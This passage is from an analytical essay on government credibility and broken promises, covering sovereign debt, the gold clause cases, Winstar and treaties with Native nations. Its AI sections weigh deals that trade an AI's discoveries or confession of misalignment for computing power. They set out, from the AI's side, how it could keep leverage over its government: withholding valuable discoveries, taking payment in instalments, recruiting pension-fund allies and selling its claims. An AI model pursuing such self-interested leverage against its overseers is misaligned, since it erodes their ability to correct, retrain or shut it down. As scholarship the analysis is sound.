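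Rich countries also expropriate investors, or do something that resembles it. Thomas and Worrall note that Britain raised its basic tax on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. But the price of oil more than doubled over the same period. A company that earned 100 and kept 55 under the old rate would keep 50 under the new one if its earnings had doubled to 200. Whether the increase broke a promise depends on whether Britain had promised the companies a particular tax rate or only a reasonable profit.

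A government may instead admit that it broke its promise and argue that it had no choice. International law allows this defence of necessity only if the breach was the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and the state did not help cause that danger.

In the 1990s Argentina attracted foreign investors to its gas companies by promising to set gas prices in dollars. In January 2002, during the financial crisis, it converted the prices into pesos at one peso to the dollar, and the peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value. Two American investors, CMS and LG&E, brought separate arbitration claims. In 2005 the CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea of necessity and awarded the company $133 million. A year later the LG&E tribunal excused Argentina from liability for about seventeen months of the same crisis. Both tribunals found that Argentina had broken its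 obligations, but neither found expropriation.

### An AI that delivers before it is paid

None of these researchers wrote about AI, but their reasoning applies fairly directly to the computing contract. The AI hands over the treatment at the start and waits twenty years for its payments, just as the mining company spends 100 at the start and waits ten years to earn it back. The AI may be worse off, because hospitals can go on using the treatment without its help, whereas the mining company can still bargain for 1 a year because the state wants it to keep running the mine.

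The computing contract also gives the government its reward from the first day, which reverses the order Thomas and Worrall recommend. In their contract the state, the party able to seize everything, has to wait for its reward.

An AI is in a similar position if, in return for a promise of computing power, it admits that it is misaligned and has been hiding its real goals. Once it confesses, the government has what it wanted and can retrain the AI. It now has a good safety reason to do so, as well as a selfish one. Retraining might remove the goals the AI wanted the computing power for. The mining company loses its mine, but it still exists and can spend any compensation it eventually receives.

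Smaller exchanges would protect an AI much better. If it divided a research programme into twenty parts and received 100 units of computing power for each one before starting the next, the most it could lose to a broken promise would be 100 units, compared with 2,000 under the original contract. It could also hand over minor discoveries first and hold back the valuable ones until the government had more to lose by cheating it.

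Trading in installments works only for things that an AI can deliver in parts. Half a treatment might be useless to hospitals, or it might be enough for the government's own scientists to finish developing it. A confession is especially hard to divide, because the first piece of evidence reveals that the AI is misaligned. Paying before the confession would protect the AI, but an AI could take the computing power and confess to nothing, or invent a confession to collect the payment.

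The record on oil prices suggests that governments are most tempted to seize assets that have become more expensive. A contract for a fixed number of machines becomes more expensive to honour when the price of computing power rises. As another precaution, the AI could agree in advance that deliveries would fall from 100 units a year to 60 if the price doubled. Those 60 units would be worth as much as 120 at the old price, and the government would have less to gain by taking the machines.

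The last instalment would remain a problem. If both sides know that the programme ends with the twentieth part, or that a newer system will then replace the AI, the government has no reason to pay for that part after receiving it. The AI could insist on being paid for it in advance, but the government would then have to trust the AI to deliver.

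## Whether a state can bind itself and its successors

Once an AI has handed over its last discovery, it can no longer threaten to withhold more. It would then need a government that could not break its promise, or could do so only with the consent of someone who would refuse. Rulers have sometimes given up power to make their promises binding, because lenders charge less when a borrower cannot easily cheat them. But a legislature can usually repeal a law it passed to bind itself.

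### How Parliament changed the Crown's credit

The early Stuart kings of England were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I made lenders in London advance almost £100,000 for one year at 10%. When the year ended he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that they renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

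According to the reputation theory, the need for future loans should have restrained these kings. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that it failed to, because the kings were short of money and nobody could stop them. They could issue rules without Parliament and reverse unwelcome judgments in their own court, the Star Chamber. They also paid the judges and dismissed two chief justices who had ruled against them.

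Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court, in 1641, but Charles II still suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672. The larger change came after Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary in 1688–89. The Crown then needed Parliament's consent to raise new taxes or change the terms of a loan, and Parliament could audit its spending. The Crown could also no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament assigned a particular new tax to each long-term loan, so the king did not decide every year whether to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to one large loan became the Bank of England, which then handled the government's loans, so a king who stopped paying his old debts would have had trouble drawing on new loans.

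In North and Weingast's account, these rules worked because people with money to lend had a veto in Parliament over any attempt to cheat them. The Crown also had reason to take Parliament seriously, since opponents of the Crown had already dethroned Charles I and James II.

The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720, roughly the size of the economy. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. If a lender could earn 4% safely elsewhere, a rate of 14% would compensate for about a 9% chance each year of losing everything, and a rate of 6% for about a 2% chance.

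Parliament could in principle have cheated lenders as the kings had. North and Weingast argue that it didn't because taking someone's property now required the Crown, Parliament and the courts to cooperate, and because the ruling Whig party drew its support from people with commercial interests who wanted the courts left alone. They do not think members of Parliament had better motives than the kings.

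### Doubts about 1688

The dates do not fit this story well. The loans at 14% came five years after the Revolution, so rates began to fall well after the new rules took effect. According to *1689 uncovering the world new institutionalism created*, the economic historian Gregory Clark found no break in interest rates on government debt after 1688 and inferred that property had probably been secure long before.

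Sussman and Yafeh's *Constitutions and commitment* (2002) found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century and rose and fell with political instability. British rates also moved together with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions in the European money market explain part of their decline. The paper also argues that the volume of debt stayed low for nearly a century, which is hard to reconcile with North and Weingast's figure for 1720. A later version reports that the risk premium on British debt even increased in the decades after the Revolution.

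Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends 1688 as a turning point but credits different reforms from those North and Weingast chose. The best evidence for a turning point is the growth of the debt. The Crown borrowed more than £15 million in nine years, which lenders would hardly have provided, even at high rates, if they had expected it to behave as it had in 1672. The critics' evidence suggests that lenders took decades to trust the new arrangement fully, and that a written rule alone did not win their trust.

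The political scientist David Stasavage offers an explanation that fits both findings. He argues that a constitution with several veto points protects lenders only if people who care about lenders control at least one of them. In Britain, government creditors were closely tied to the Whigs, while the Tories drew much of their support from landowners who resented paying taxes to service the debt. Stasavage found that the cost of borrowing tended to fall when the Whigs were in power and rise when the Tories were, although the constitution was the same under both. Before the Tories took office in 1710, the Bank of England's directors went to Queen Anne to warn her against changing her ministers.

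Britain's rules made promises to lenders credible because the lenders, or their allies, helped run the government. Creditors without a party in Parliament would have gained little from Parliament's veto.

### The cancelled gold clauses

The United States has a written constitution and courts that can strike down acts of Congress, so it should be better than eighteenth-century Britain at keeping promises. The hardest test came in 1933. Most long-term American debts, public and private, then contained a gold clause, which protected lenders against a cut in the dollar's gold value by entitling them to payment in gold coin of a fixed weight or its value in dollars.

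President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to devalue the dollar to raise prices and help farmers and other debtors. His government first required people to sell it their gold at $20.67 an ounce. On 5 June 1933, Congress declared contract clauses promising payment in gold to be "against public policy" and provided that paper money would settle every debt, dollar for dollar, including the government's existing debts. In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the price of gold to $35 an ounce. Without that law, a lender could then have claimed $1.69 for each dollar promised in gold.

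John Perry owned a $10,000 bond that the U.S. government issued in 1918 to pay for the First World War. It promised payment in "United States gold coin of the present standard of value". He asked for $16,931.25, and the Treasury offered $10,000. In *Perry v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided five to four in February 1935, the government argued that earlier Congresses could not stop a later one from regulating the currency.

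Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes rejected that argument. The Constitution gives Congress the power to borrow "on the credit of the United States". If Congress could alter its own promises whenever they became inconvenient, he wrote, that credit would be "an illusory pledge". He distinguished the government's bonds from private contracts, which Congress could override to regulate money. He also relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids anyone to question the validity of the public debt. He concluded that Congress had acted unconstitutionally when it cancelled the gold clause in Perry's bond.

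Perry still got nothing, because Hughes reasoned that a court can award only what a breach has cost the plaintiff. If the Treasury had given Perry the gold, he could not lawfully have exported it or sold it freely at home. He could have used it only as money, and it would have bought no more than the paper dollars he had been offered. Consumer prices were lower in 1934 than in 1918, so $10,000 bought somewhat more than when the government issued the bond. Hughes concluded that paying Perry $16,931.25 would be an "unjustified enrichment".

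In effect, the government escaped liability by making what it had promised worthless to its owner. The four dissenting justices called the government's conduct repudiation. Justice Harlan Stone, who agreed that Perry should lose, saw little point in telling him that he had an inviolable right while denying him any remedy. Stone added that Congress could always withdraw its consent to such lawsuits, and later in 1935 Congress did so for claims based on gold clauses.

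Roosevelt had drafted a radio address explaining why he would not obey a ruling against him. The five justices who ruled for him may have worried that he would defy them, though nobody can show that this worry changed their votes.

Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* summarises the economist Randall Kroszner's study of market prices on the day of the ruling. Corporate bonds rose by an average of 0.89%, although their owners had just lost the right to 69% more money. Enforcing the clauses would have bankrupted many companies, and a lender does better with a dollar from a solvent borrower than with a claim to $1.69 from a bankrupt one. Shares in companies with debt rose by 5%, compared with 3.5% for those without. But government bonds with gold clauses fell. Investors had little doubt that the government could have paid in full, so its creditors gained nothing from the debt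 relief.

The US government hardly suffered for cancelling the gold clauses in its bonds in 1933. Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin (2015), in *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*, calculate that bondholders lost 41%, measured in gold. Yet for every dollar of debt the Treasury offered, investors bid for $5.23 in the three years before Congress acted and $5.93 in the three years after. Holders of maturing gold-clause debt exchanged more than 80% of it for new securities without the clause. After the devaluation, the Treasury paid only 0.04 to 0.08 percentage points more in yearly interest on new bonds without the clause than on old bonds with it.

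Some investors did look for something safer, and yields on comparable British, French and Swiss bonds fell by several percentage points after June 1933 as buyers bid up their prices. But Americans held most of the Treasury's debt, and in the middle of the Depression, with gold hoarding now illegal, they may have seen few better places for their money. Edwards and colleagues think investors regarded the breach as an excusable default, like the defaults after disasters in Grossman and Van Huyck's model. If so, the court and investors reached similar conclusions, and neither gave the government much reason to keep its promise.

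### When Congress had to pay

The state lost in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Hundreds of savings and loan institutions, known as thrifts, failed in the early 1980s, and the federal insurance fund could not afford to repay all their depositors. Regulators therefore persuaded healthier companies to take over the failed thrifts. Suppose a thrift owed its depositors $100 million and had assets worth $80 million. The buyer took on the $20 million shortfall, and in return regulators let it count that amount as an asset, called supervisory goodwill, toward the capital it was required to hold.

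In 1989 Congress banned this accounting as unsound. Three companies that had taken over failed thrifts sued. Regulators had seized and liquidated two of them for falling short of the new capital requirements. Seven of the nine justices held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, though they disagreed about why.

Justice David Souter, writing for four of the seven, began with the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who held that one parliament cannot bind the next. American law has always qualified that principle. In 1795 Georgia's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold an enormous area of western land for less than two cents an acre. Voters threw them out, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers, partly because the Constitution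 forbids states to impair contracts. No such clause applies to the federal government, and Souter admitted that how far it could bind future Congresses was "somewhat obscure".

Souter avoided the problem of one Congress binding another by reading the thrifts' contracts narrowly. On his reading, the regulators had promised that the government would bear the cost if the law changed, not that Congress would leave the law alone. Congress could ban the accounting, as it had, but the government would have to pay for the damage. Souter compared this to ordinary insurance and contrasted it with a promise of permanent tax exemption, which a court could enforce only by blocking the power to tax. Courts uphold that kind of promise only if the contract gives up the power in unmistakable terms.

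The government also argued that it should not be liable for a general law passed in the public interest. Souter and two other justices replied that it could not use this defence when the law's substantial effect was to release it from its own bad bargains. Their reasoning resembles that of *Lynch v. United States* (1934), in which the Court refused to let Congress save money by cancelling insurance policies the government had sold to soldiers. The Court called such a cancellation "not the practice of economy, but an act of repudiation".

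The clearest difference between Perry and the thrifts is that the thrifts could show a loss. Regulators had closed two of them, while Perry had $10,000 that bought as much as before. But the Court could have applied Hughes's method to the thrifts too, and said that their goodwill had no value once no thrift could lawfully count it as capital. The wording of the contracts does not fully separate the cases either, because Hughes read the gold clause as an assurance against a fall in the dollar, which also makes the government bear a risk.

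The cost of ruling against the government probably mattered as well. About $12 billion of federal gold-clause debt was outstanding when the Court heard Perry's case, so paying an extra 69% on all of it would have cost about $8 billion, or an eighth of the country's yearly output. Paying would also have undermined a popular president's central economic policy. The thrifts' claims came to less than half a percent of yearly output, and Congress could pay them without giving up its new banking rules.

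The ruling did not lead to quick payment. About 120 similar cases, claiming $20 billion to $30 billion in total, were then before the federal courts. By July 2001, five years after the ruling, the trial court had concluded only fifteen, nine by dismissal and six by settlement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*. The last case ended in December 2015, 26 years after Congress changed the law, according to *United States v. Winstar Corp*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

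### Governments that disown their predecessors

Perry and the thrifts dealt with a government that accepted its predecessors' contracts as its own, but some governments come to power by opposing the people who made the promises.

In December 1905 the St Petersburg Soviet, a council of workers' delegates, joined other revolutionary groups in warning that they would not allow repayment of loans the tsar took out while he was at war with his own people. French investors bought a huge new Russian loan a few months later. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 and annulled the tsar's debts early the next year. Their decree cancelled all foreign loans but promised new certificates to Russians of modest means who held small amounts of domestic debt, a group whose support the Bolsheviks wanted.

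Investors in Paris kept paying a substantial fraction of face value for Russian bonds for months after the decree repudiating them, according to the economic historian Kim Oosterlinck. They could hope that the Bolsheviks would lose the civil war, that a new government would want foreign credit, or that France would compensate its own citizens. The first two hopes failed. France had paid some of the interest during the war, but it stopped. In the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a tiny part of what the bondholders claimed.

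The winners of a civil war can write repudiation into the constitution. The section of the Fourteenth Amendment that Hughes quoted in Perry's case protects the debt of the United States, including the money the Union had borrowed to fight the war. The same section forbids the United States or any state to pay debts "incurred in aid of insurrection or rebellion", and declares them void. People who had lent to the Confederacy therefore lost any chance of repayment in 1868, and a later Congress could not have repaid them by ordinary law.

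A successor who wins power at an election can also refuse to pay. By 1843 eight American states and the territory of Florida had stopped paying interest on their debts, which they had taken on mostly for canals, railways and banks. Several of them, including Pennsylvania and Maryland, raised taxes and resumed payment within a few years. In Mississippi, whether to pay the bonds became the main issue of the 1841 election. The candidate for governor who opposed payment won, and the legislature repudiated $5 million of bonds the next year. In 1875 the state amended its constitution to forbid payment.

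The federal Constitution forbade Mississippi to impair contracts, but that did not help the bondholders, because the state could refuse to be sued. Some of them eventually gave their bonds to Monaco, hoping that a foreign country could sue. In 1934, a year before it decided Perry's case, the Supreme Court ruled that Monaco could not sue without Mississippi's consent.

Successors often claim that they owe nothing because the earlier government had no right to borrow in the people's name. The best-known version of this argument is the doctrine of odious debt, which the Russian jurist Alexander Sack set out in 1927. He held that a successor need not pay a debt if a despotic regime took it on against the interests of the population and the lender knew this.

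Governments have rarely won by arguing that a predecessor's debts were odious. One partial exception involved Costa Rica, whose legislature cancelled the contracts of Federico Tinoco, a dictator who had fled the country in 1919. Britain took up the claim of the Royal Bank of Canada, which had lent him money. William Howard Taft, then chief justice of the United States, arbitrated the dispute in 1923 and held that Tinoco's government could bind its successors even though it had come to power by force. But he rejected the bank's claim because the bank had known that Tinoco was taking the money for himself and his brother as they prepared to leave. After apartheid ended in 1994, South Africa's new government chose to pay the old regime's debts because it feared that defaulting would damage its credit. From 2004 onwards, Iraq's creditors forgave most of Saddam Hussein's debts without conceding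 that they were odious.

West Germany did more than most successor governments to honor earlier debts. In 1953 it agreed to pay debts from the 1920s on which Hitler's government had defaulted, in return for a large reduction in what it owed. The agreement postponed some of the interest until Germany reunited, and Germany made the last of those payments in 2010. West Germany in 1953 wanted foreign credit and acceptance by the countries that had defeated it, so its decision does not show that successors usually feel bound by their predecessors' debts.

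The legal scholar Odette Lienau argues that the rule that a new regime must pay its predecessor's debts has varied over time. After the First World War, lenders competed with each other, and some were willing to treat a new regime as a separate borrower. After the Second World War, large lenders coordinated more closely and came to treat a country as the same debtor whoever governed it. On her account, refusing to pay an illegitimate predecessor's debts harms a government's reputation only when lenders have agreed to count the refusal as a breach.

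Armijo and Sood (2025), in *Norms and Troubled Sovereign International Debt*, call the modern version of the rule Sanctity of Contract. It assumes that both sides entered the contract freely, and it blames the debtor for any failure to pay, whatever the circumstances. They consider it the most influential norm in debt negotiations over the past fifty years, and they cite several economists who found that Latin American debtors got better terms in the 1930s than in the 1980s. They also describe three rival ideas that would make lenders share more of the losses. This history suggests that the norm changes, but it does not show how much the norm affects what governments pay. Creditors became better organised at about the same time, and that alone might explain why governments paid more.

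### An AI without a party

Applying this history to AI systems is an inference. In Stasavage's account of Britain, lenders were safe when their allies ran the government, but AI systems cannot vote and have no party. A right to own property would put an AI in the position of a foreign holder of Mississippi's bonds, who had a constitutional clause supporting his claim but could not make the state obey it. Congress has broken treaties with Indian nations whose members could not vote, and the courts rarely stopped it.

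An AI could try to recruit human allies by giving them a stake in the government's promise, much as the Bank of England gave the government's lenders a common interest. Suppose it sold pension funds half of the computing power it was due to receive. A government that took back the machines would hurt retired voters. But the government could pay the pension funds and cancel only the AI's half, much as the Bolsheviks spared Russians with small savings. The arrangement would protect the AI only if the contract made it hard to tell the two halves apart.

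Giving AIs votes or seats in a legislature would protect them better, but Hoel and Aguirre fear that even much weaker rights would disempower humans. Voters who shared that fear might support a candidate who promised to take the rights away.

The gold clause cases suggest how a court might excuse a government from paying damages for a broken promise to an AI. Congress could pass a safety law that limited how much computing power any AI may control. Following Hughes, a judge could then hold that the government had broken a contract promising an AI more computing power than the law allowed, but owed nothing because the AI could not lawfully have used it. If the limit were sensible policy, investors would also be more likely to excuse the breach.

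A contract modelled on the thrifts' would do more for the AI. It could state that Congress remains free to pass any safety law, but that the government must pay a specified sum if such a law stops the deliveries. Setting the sum in advance would keep a judge from valuing the lost computing power at zero. The government could still switch the machines off, as a safety-minded legislature would insist, and the AI would have a claim to money in place of the computing power.

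A human trustee would still have to hold the claim, and an AI that had to wait as long as the last thrifts did would probably be obsolete before the money arrived. In *Winstar*, Souter also wrote that the government could not escape a contract by passing a law that made its own contracts unenforceable. That helps an AI only if its agreement counts as a contract, and under a definition like Tennessee's it might not.

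A twenty-year contract with the United States would span at least four presidential elections. Judging by Oklahoma's vote on AI personhood, a candidate who promised to stop giving scarce electricity and machines to an AI would risk little. He might well call the contract odious, but by Sack's definition he would be wrong if an elected government had signed it openly and the treatment had saved lives. He would have a better case if officials had agreed to it in secret and the AI had known they were hiding it from the public. An official who kept the contract quiet to avoid a fight with voters would therefore make it easier for the next government to cancel it.

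## Which promises are broken first

A government short of machines might be able to supply its air force, hospitals and tax offices, but not an AI as well. It would then have to choose which promise to break. Governments short of money have made that choice many times, and the payments they missed show whom they put last.

### Who gets paid in a debt crisis

*The Seniority Structure of Sovereign Debt* (Schlegl, Trebesch and Wright, 2019) ranks foreign lenders by arrears, the payments a government has missed, as a share of the debt owed to them. Governments were least behind with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), followed by the World Bank and similar lenders, and then bondholders. They were further behind with banks and foreign governments, and furthest behind with companies that had supplied goods on credit.

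Foreign governments also took larger haircuts than private lenders on average. This seems inconsistent with the idea that states pay whoever is most powerful, since the IMF has no army and several of the governments that rank below ordinary bondholders have large ones. The IMF has an advantage because it lends in a crisis, when nobody else will. Foreign governments often lend for diplomatic reasons and may accept a loss to keep an ally. Governments can easily delay paying suppliers, because a finance ministry can leave an invoice unpaid for a year without announcing anything.

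### When a government defaults on its own citizens

That ranking leaves out a government's own citizens, who are often its largest group of lenders. Reinhart and Rogoff (2008), in *The Forgotten History of Domestic Debt*, assembled records for 64 countries, most going back to 1914, and found that debt issued under a government's own law averaged almost two-thirds of its total debt. They counted 68 open defaults on such debt, against 250 on foreign debt since 1800. The true number of domestic defaults is probably higher, because the foreign press seldom reports them. Argentina defaulted on its domestic debt in 1982, 1989 and 2001. Only the 1989 default did not coincide with a new foreign default, and few people outside Argentina have heard of it.

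Governments tend to be in worse economic trouble when they default on their own citizens than when they default only on foreigners. According to VoxEU's *The next (but not new) frontier for sovereign default*, output falls by about 8% on average in a domestic default, much more than in a purely foreign one, and inflation rises sharply. This suggests that governments wait longer before they stop paying their own people. But a domestic default may also cause more of the damage than a foreign one does, because local banks and savers own the bonds.

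Governments can also cheat their citizens through inflation, without defaulting. While India was rescheduling its foreign debt in the 1970s, its banks lent to each other at 6.6% in 1973, when prices rose 21.2%, and at 13.5% in 1974, when prices rose 26.6%. Money lent at those rates for both years lost about a fifth of its purchasing power. Reinhart and Rogoff leave such losses out of their 68 cases. They think governments default openly when inflation would do too much harm to the banks, or when the debt is short-term or linked to prices, since only very high inflation would then reduce it much.

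Researchers have found little support for the common view that governments always treat citizens worse than foreigners. Citizens can vote, but they are also the only lenders a government can tax, and it repays them in a currency it controls.

### Selling the claim to someone the state will pay

A government can pay one group and cheat another only if it knows who holds its debt when payment is due. Broner, Martin and Ventura argue in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* (2010) that creditors can therefore protect themselves by selling their bonds on the secondary market, where investors trade bonds already issued.

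Suppose two citizens, Anna and Ben, each represent many people like them and each earn 120. Their government owes foreigners 40 and would have to tax each citizen 20 to pay. It cares equally about Anna and Ben and not at all about foreigners, and nobody can punish it for defaulting, so it will refuse to pay any foreigner who presents a bond. The foreigners know this and offer their bonds for whatever they can get. Anna expects the government to pay its own citizens, so she would gladly buy a bond that promises 1 for 0.60. Ben expects the same, and competition between buyers pushes the price up to 1. Suppose Anna ends up with all 40 bonds.

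The government must now decide whether to pay Anna. If it taxes both citizens 20 and gives her 40, she has 120 − 40 − 20 + 40 = 100, and Ben also has 100. If it defaults, Anna has 80 and Ben has 120. The country has 200 in total either way, because the other 40 went abroad when Anna bought the bonds. Losing 20 hurts Anna more than gaining 20 helps Ben, so the government pays. The foreigners recovered the full 40 by selling to Anna, although the government would never have paid them directly.

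Anna and Ben would both be better off if nobody bought the bonds, since each would then keep 120. But if everyone else refuses to buy, the foreigners will sell for almost nothing, and any single citizen can make an enormous profit by buying. These purchases hurt the country when payment falls due, but they help it earlier, because lenders who foresee them are willing to lend. The argument still works if the government favours one group of citizens, because members of that group can buy the bonds and the government will want to pay them.

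The result depends on what citizens expect. If they think the government will pay nobody, they will not buy the bonds, so the bonds are worthless and foreigners never lend. Broner and colleagues show that this outcome disappears if the government dislikes defaulting even slightly and nobody's behaviour depends on how it treated earlier debts.

The argument also assumes a market that works well and stays open, and the paper examines what happens when it does not. If only a few citizens can trade and they have 30 between them, bonds with a total face value of 40 sell for 30, or 0.75 per unit. If a single bank does all the country's buying, every purchase would only hand money to foreigners, so the bank offers nothing. The same happens if the government can organise its citizens into a boycott.

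A government might instead announce before trading starts that it will pay nobody. It cannot announce that it will pay only citizens, because foreigners would then sell their claims to citizens. Refusing to pay foreigners therefore also means stopping the payments citizens owe each other, which may cost more than it saves. Holders of long-term bonds are further protected because they can sell years before payment is due, before the government has decided whether to pay.

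A government's most obvious tool is capital controls, which stop its citizens from sending money abroad to buy back the debt. Officials may find it hard to tell these payments from payments for imports, so the controls can disrupt ordinary trade. Broner and colleagues point out that this would explain Martinez and Sandleris's finding that a defaulter's trade falls no more with its creditors than with other countries.

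Some evidence suggests that governments are more likely to keep promises to creditors who can sell their claims. Broner and colleagues cite Tomz's finding that governments with both bank loans and bonds defaulted substantially more often on the loans, which are harder to trade. They also cite a study of recent defaults in which foreign creditors generally did no worse than domestic ones. Ukraine, one of two exceptions, had imposed severe capital controls. *Sovereign Debt Markets in Turbulent Times*, by Erce, Ventura and colleagues, describes how domestic creditors' share of troubled countries' debt rose along with spreads during the euro crisis. In its model, citizens buy the debt because they expect the government to treat them better than foreigners, and their purchases crowd out productive investment. However, the IMF ranks above bondholders even though nobody trades its loans, so ease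 of sale is at most part of the explanation.

The United States debated early on whether a claim should lose value when it changes hands. During the Revolutionary War, Congress had paid many soldiers in certificates instead of money, and soldiers who needed cash sold theirs to speculators for a small fraction of face value. In January 1790 Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, advised Congress to pay whoever now held the certificates, arguing that nobody would trade a security if the government might later ask how the owner had acquired it. The next month James Madison proposed splitting the payment between the original holders and the buyers. The House rejected this by 36 votes to 13. The government honoured the claims, but the soldiers who had sold early had received very little because buyers doubted the government would pay.

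An AI that expected to lose its machines could similarly try to sell hospitals or universities its right to the remaining deliveries, since the government would find those buyers harder to cheat. It would need to sell before the government's intentions became obvious, and the contract and the law would have to allow the sale. American law generally voids the transfer of a claim against the federal government if it is made before the government has agreed how much it owes, with exceptions for Treasury bonds and for contractors who pledge their payments to a bank. Even if the sale succeeded, the same government could tax or seize the AI's proceeds.

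### Treaties with Native nations

Native nations could not protect themselves in this way. From 1790 Congress barred them from selling land without federal approval, and in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court refused to recognise land titles that private individuals had bought from them. They could therefore lawfully sell only to the government, whose promises they had reason to doubt.

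In the Treaty of Holston in 1791, the United States "solemnly" guaranteed to the Cherokee Nation all the land it had not given up. In 1802 the United States made a conflicting promise to Georgia. In return for the state's western lands, it would obtain the Indian land inside Georgia as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Settlers wanted the land for cotton, and prospectors found gold on it in the late 1820s. Georgia, whose citizens voted in federal elections while the Cherokee did not, then claimed authority over Cherokee territory.

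In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws on their land. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that they were a "domestic dependent nation" rather than a foreign state, so they could not bring the case directly to the Supreme Court. The Court dismissed it without deciding whether Georgia had violated their treaties. The following year Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living on Cherokee land without a permit, won a ruling that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia kept him in prison for months anyway, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokee.

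Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House, to fund the exchange of eastern lands for land west of the Mississippi. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty at New Echota for $5 million, without the consent of the Cherokee government. The Senate ratified it by a single vote, despite a petition signed by thousands of Cherokee. In 1838 soldiers forced out most of those who remained, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died.

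Congress let the Cherokee sue over the treaty in 1902, and in 1906 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $1.1 million, plus interest from 1838, for removal costs that officials had wrongly charged to the Cherokees' own fund. The treaty also entitled the nation to a delegate in the House of Representatives. The nation named one in 2019, but the House had not seated her by 2025.

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache had a more precise promise in an 1867 treaty, under which nobody could take any part of their shared reservation unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale that would open the land to settlers. The tribes objected that the commissioners had used fraud and not reached three-quarters, but Congress approved a version of the deal in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the interior secretary. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*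 (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could override an Indian treaty by passing a law, and that judges had to presume it had acted in good faith. The tribes received additional money only in the 1950s, from a commission that Congress had created to settle old claims.

The Sioux treaty of 1868, which reserved the Black Hills in present-day South Dakota for the tribe, also required three-quarters of adult men to sign any cession of land. After an army expedition reported gold there in 1874, miners poured in. The government offered $6 million for the hills in 1875, and the Sioux declined. War followed, and Congress cut off the food rations on which many Sioux depended until they gave up the land. About a tenth of the adult men signed, and Congress enacted the transfer in 1877.

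The Sioux could not sue until Congress allowed it in 1920, and they lost in 1942. Congress passed another law in 1978 so that a court could rehear the case. In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), eight of nine justices held that the government owed compensation because Congress had made no good-faith effort in 1877 to pay the land's full value, which was $17.1 million. Simple interest of 5% a year for 103 years brought the total to about $105 million. Compound interest at the same rate would have brought it to about $2.6 billion.

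A court awarded the Sioux money for the Black Hills, which the US government had promised they could keep. The Sioux refused it because accepting would have ended their claim to the land. The government kept the money in an account that has since grown to more than $1 billion.

### Soldiers who could not vote

The Philippines was an American territory when the Second World War began. In July 1941 Roosevelt called its army into American service, and about 250,000 Filipinos eventually fought under American command. Officials told them they would receive veterans' benefits like other American soldiers. In early 1946, months before Philippine independence, Congress declared that their service did not count as active service for most of those benefits. Congress kept compensation for injury and death, at half the usual rate, and provided $200 million for the Philippine army.

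An estimate at the time put the cost of full benefits at roughly $3 billion, and Congress was cutting its wartime budget. President Harry Truman signed the law but said that it did not release the country from its moral obligation. No lender or foreign government penalized the United States for the decision.

In 2009 Congress included $198 million for the surviving veterans in an economic stimulus law. American citizens got $15,000 each, worth about $1,400 in 1946 prices, and non-citizens got $9,000. By then, a 1990 law had let many of the veterans become citizens, Filipino Americans had become a sizeable group of voters, and Daniel Inouye, himself a disabled veteran of the war, chaired the Senate committee that controls spending. Paying the veterans also cost much less because most of them had died.

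### A powerful owner that became an enemy

Russia's central bank had neither the Cherokees' nor the veterans' weakness. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of its reserves. The bank still owns the reserves but cannot withdraw or sell them. Most are at Euroclear, the Belgian settlement system that had been due to handle Peru's payment. The institutions holding the reserves had ordinary contracts with the bank as a depositor, and international law gives a foreign central bank's property unusually strong protection. Keeping those promises would have let Russia use the money to finance its invasion.

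European governments have been cautious about going further. In 2024 they began taking most of what Euroclear earned by investing Russia's idle cash, and the G7 countries lent Ukraine $50 billion to be repaid from such earnings. The EU argued that Russia had no right to those earnings under Euroclear's terms. If Russia's central bank could otherwise have earned 3% a year, four years without interest amounts to a haircut of about 11%.

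In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite. Until then, every member state had to agree to renew it every six months. Days later EU leaders failed to agree on a loan to Ukraine funded with the frozen money, and instead borrowed €90 billion on the EU's own credit. Belgium feared that it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the scheme, and some officials worried that other central banks would move their reserves out of euros. Russia's central bank had already sued Euroclear in a Moscow court, and Russia could seize Western assets on its own territory.

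For comparison, when the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of Afghanistan's reserves. In 2022 it moved half to a foundation in Switzerland, out of the Taliban's control, and kept the rest in New York while families of victims of the September 11 attacks tried to claim it. Neither government got its money back, but the weaker one lost control of its principal sooner. A government's power seems to have affected how far the holders of its reserves went more than whether they acted.

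Hostility need not prevent repayment forever, either. Iran had paid the United States $400 million for weapons that the United States did not deliver after the 1979 revolution. In January 2016, as Iran released several American prisoners, the United States agreed to return the money with $1.3 billion in interest. That is about 4% a year, compounded, compared with less than 2% for the Sioux award. Iran had a claim before an international tribunal in The Hague and held prisoners whom the United States wanted back.

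### Whether weakness explains the breach

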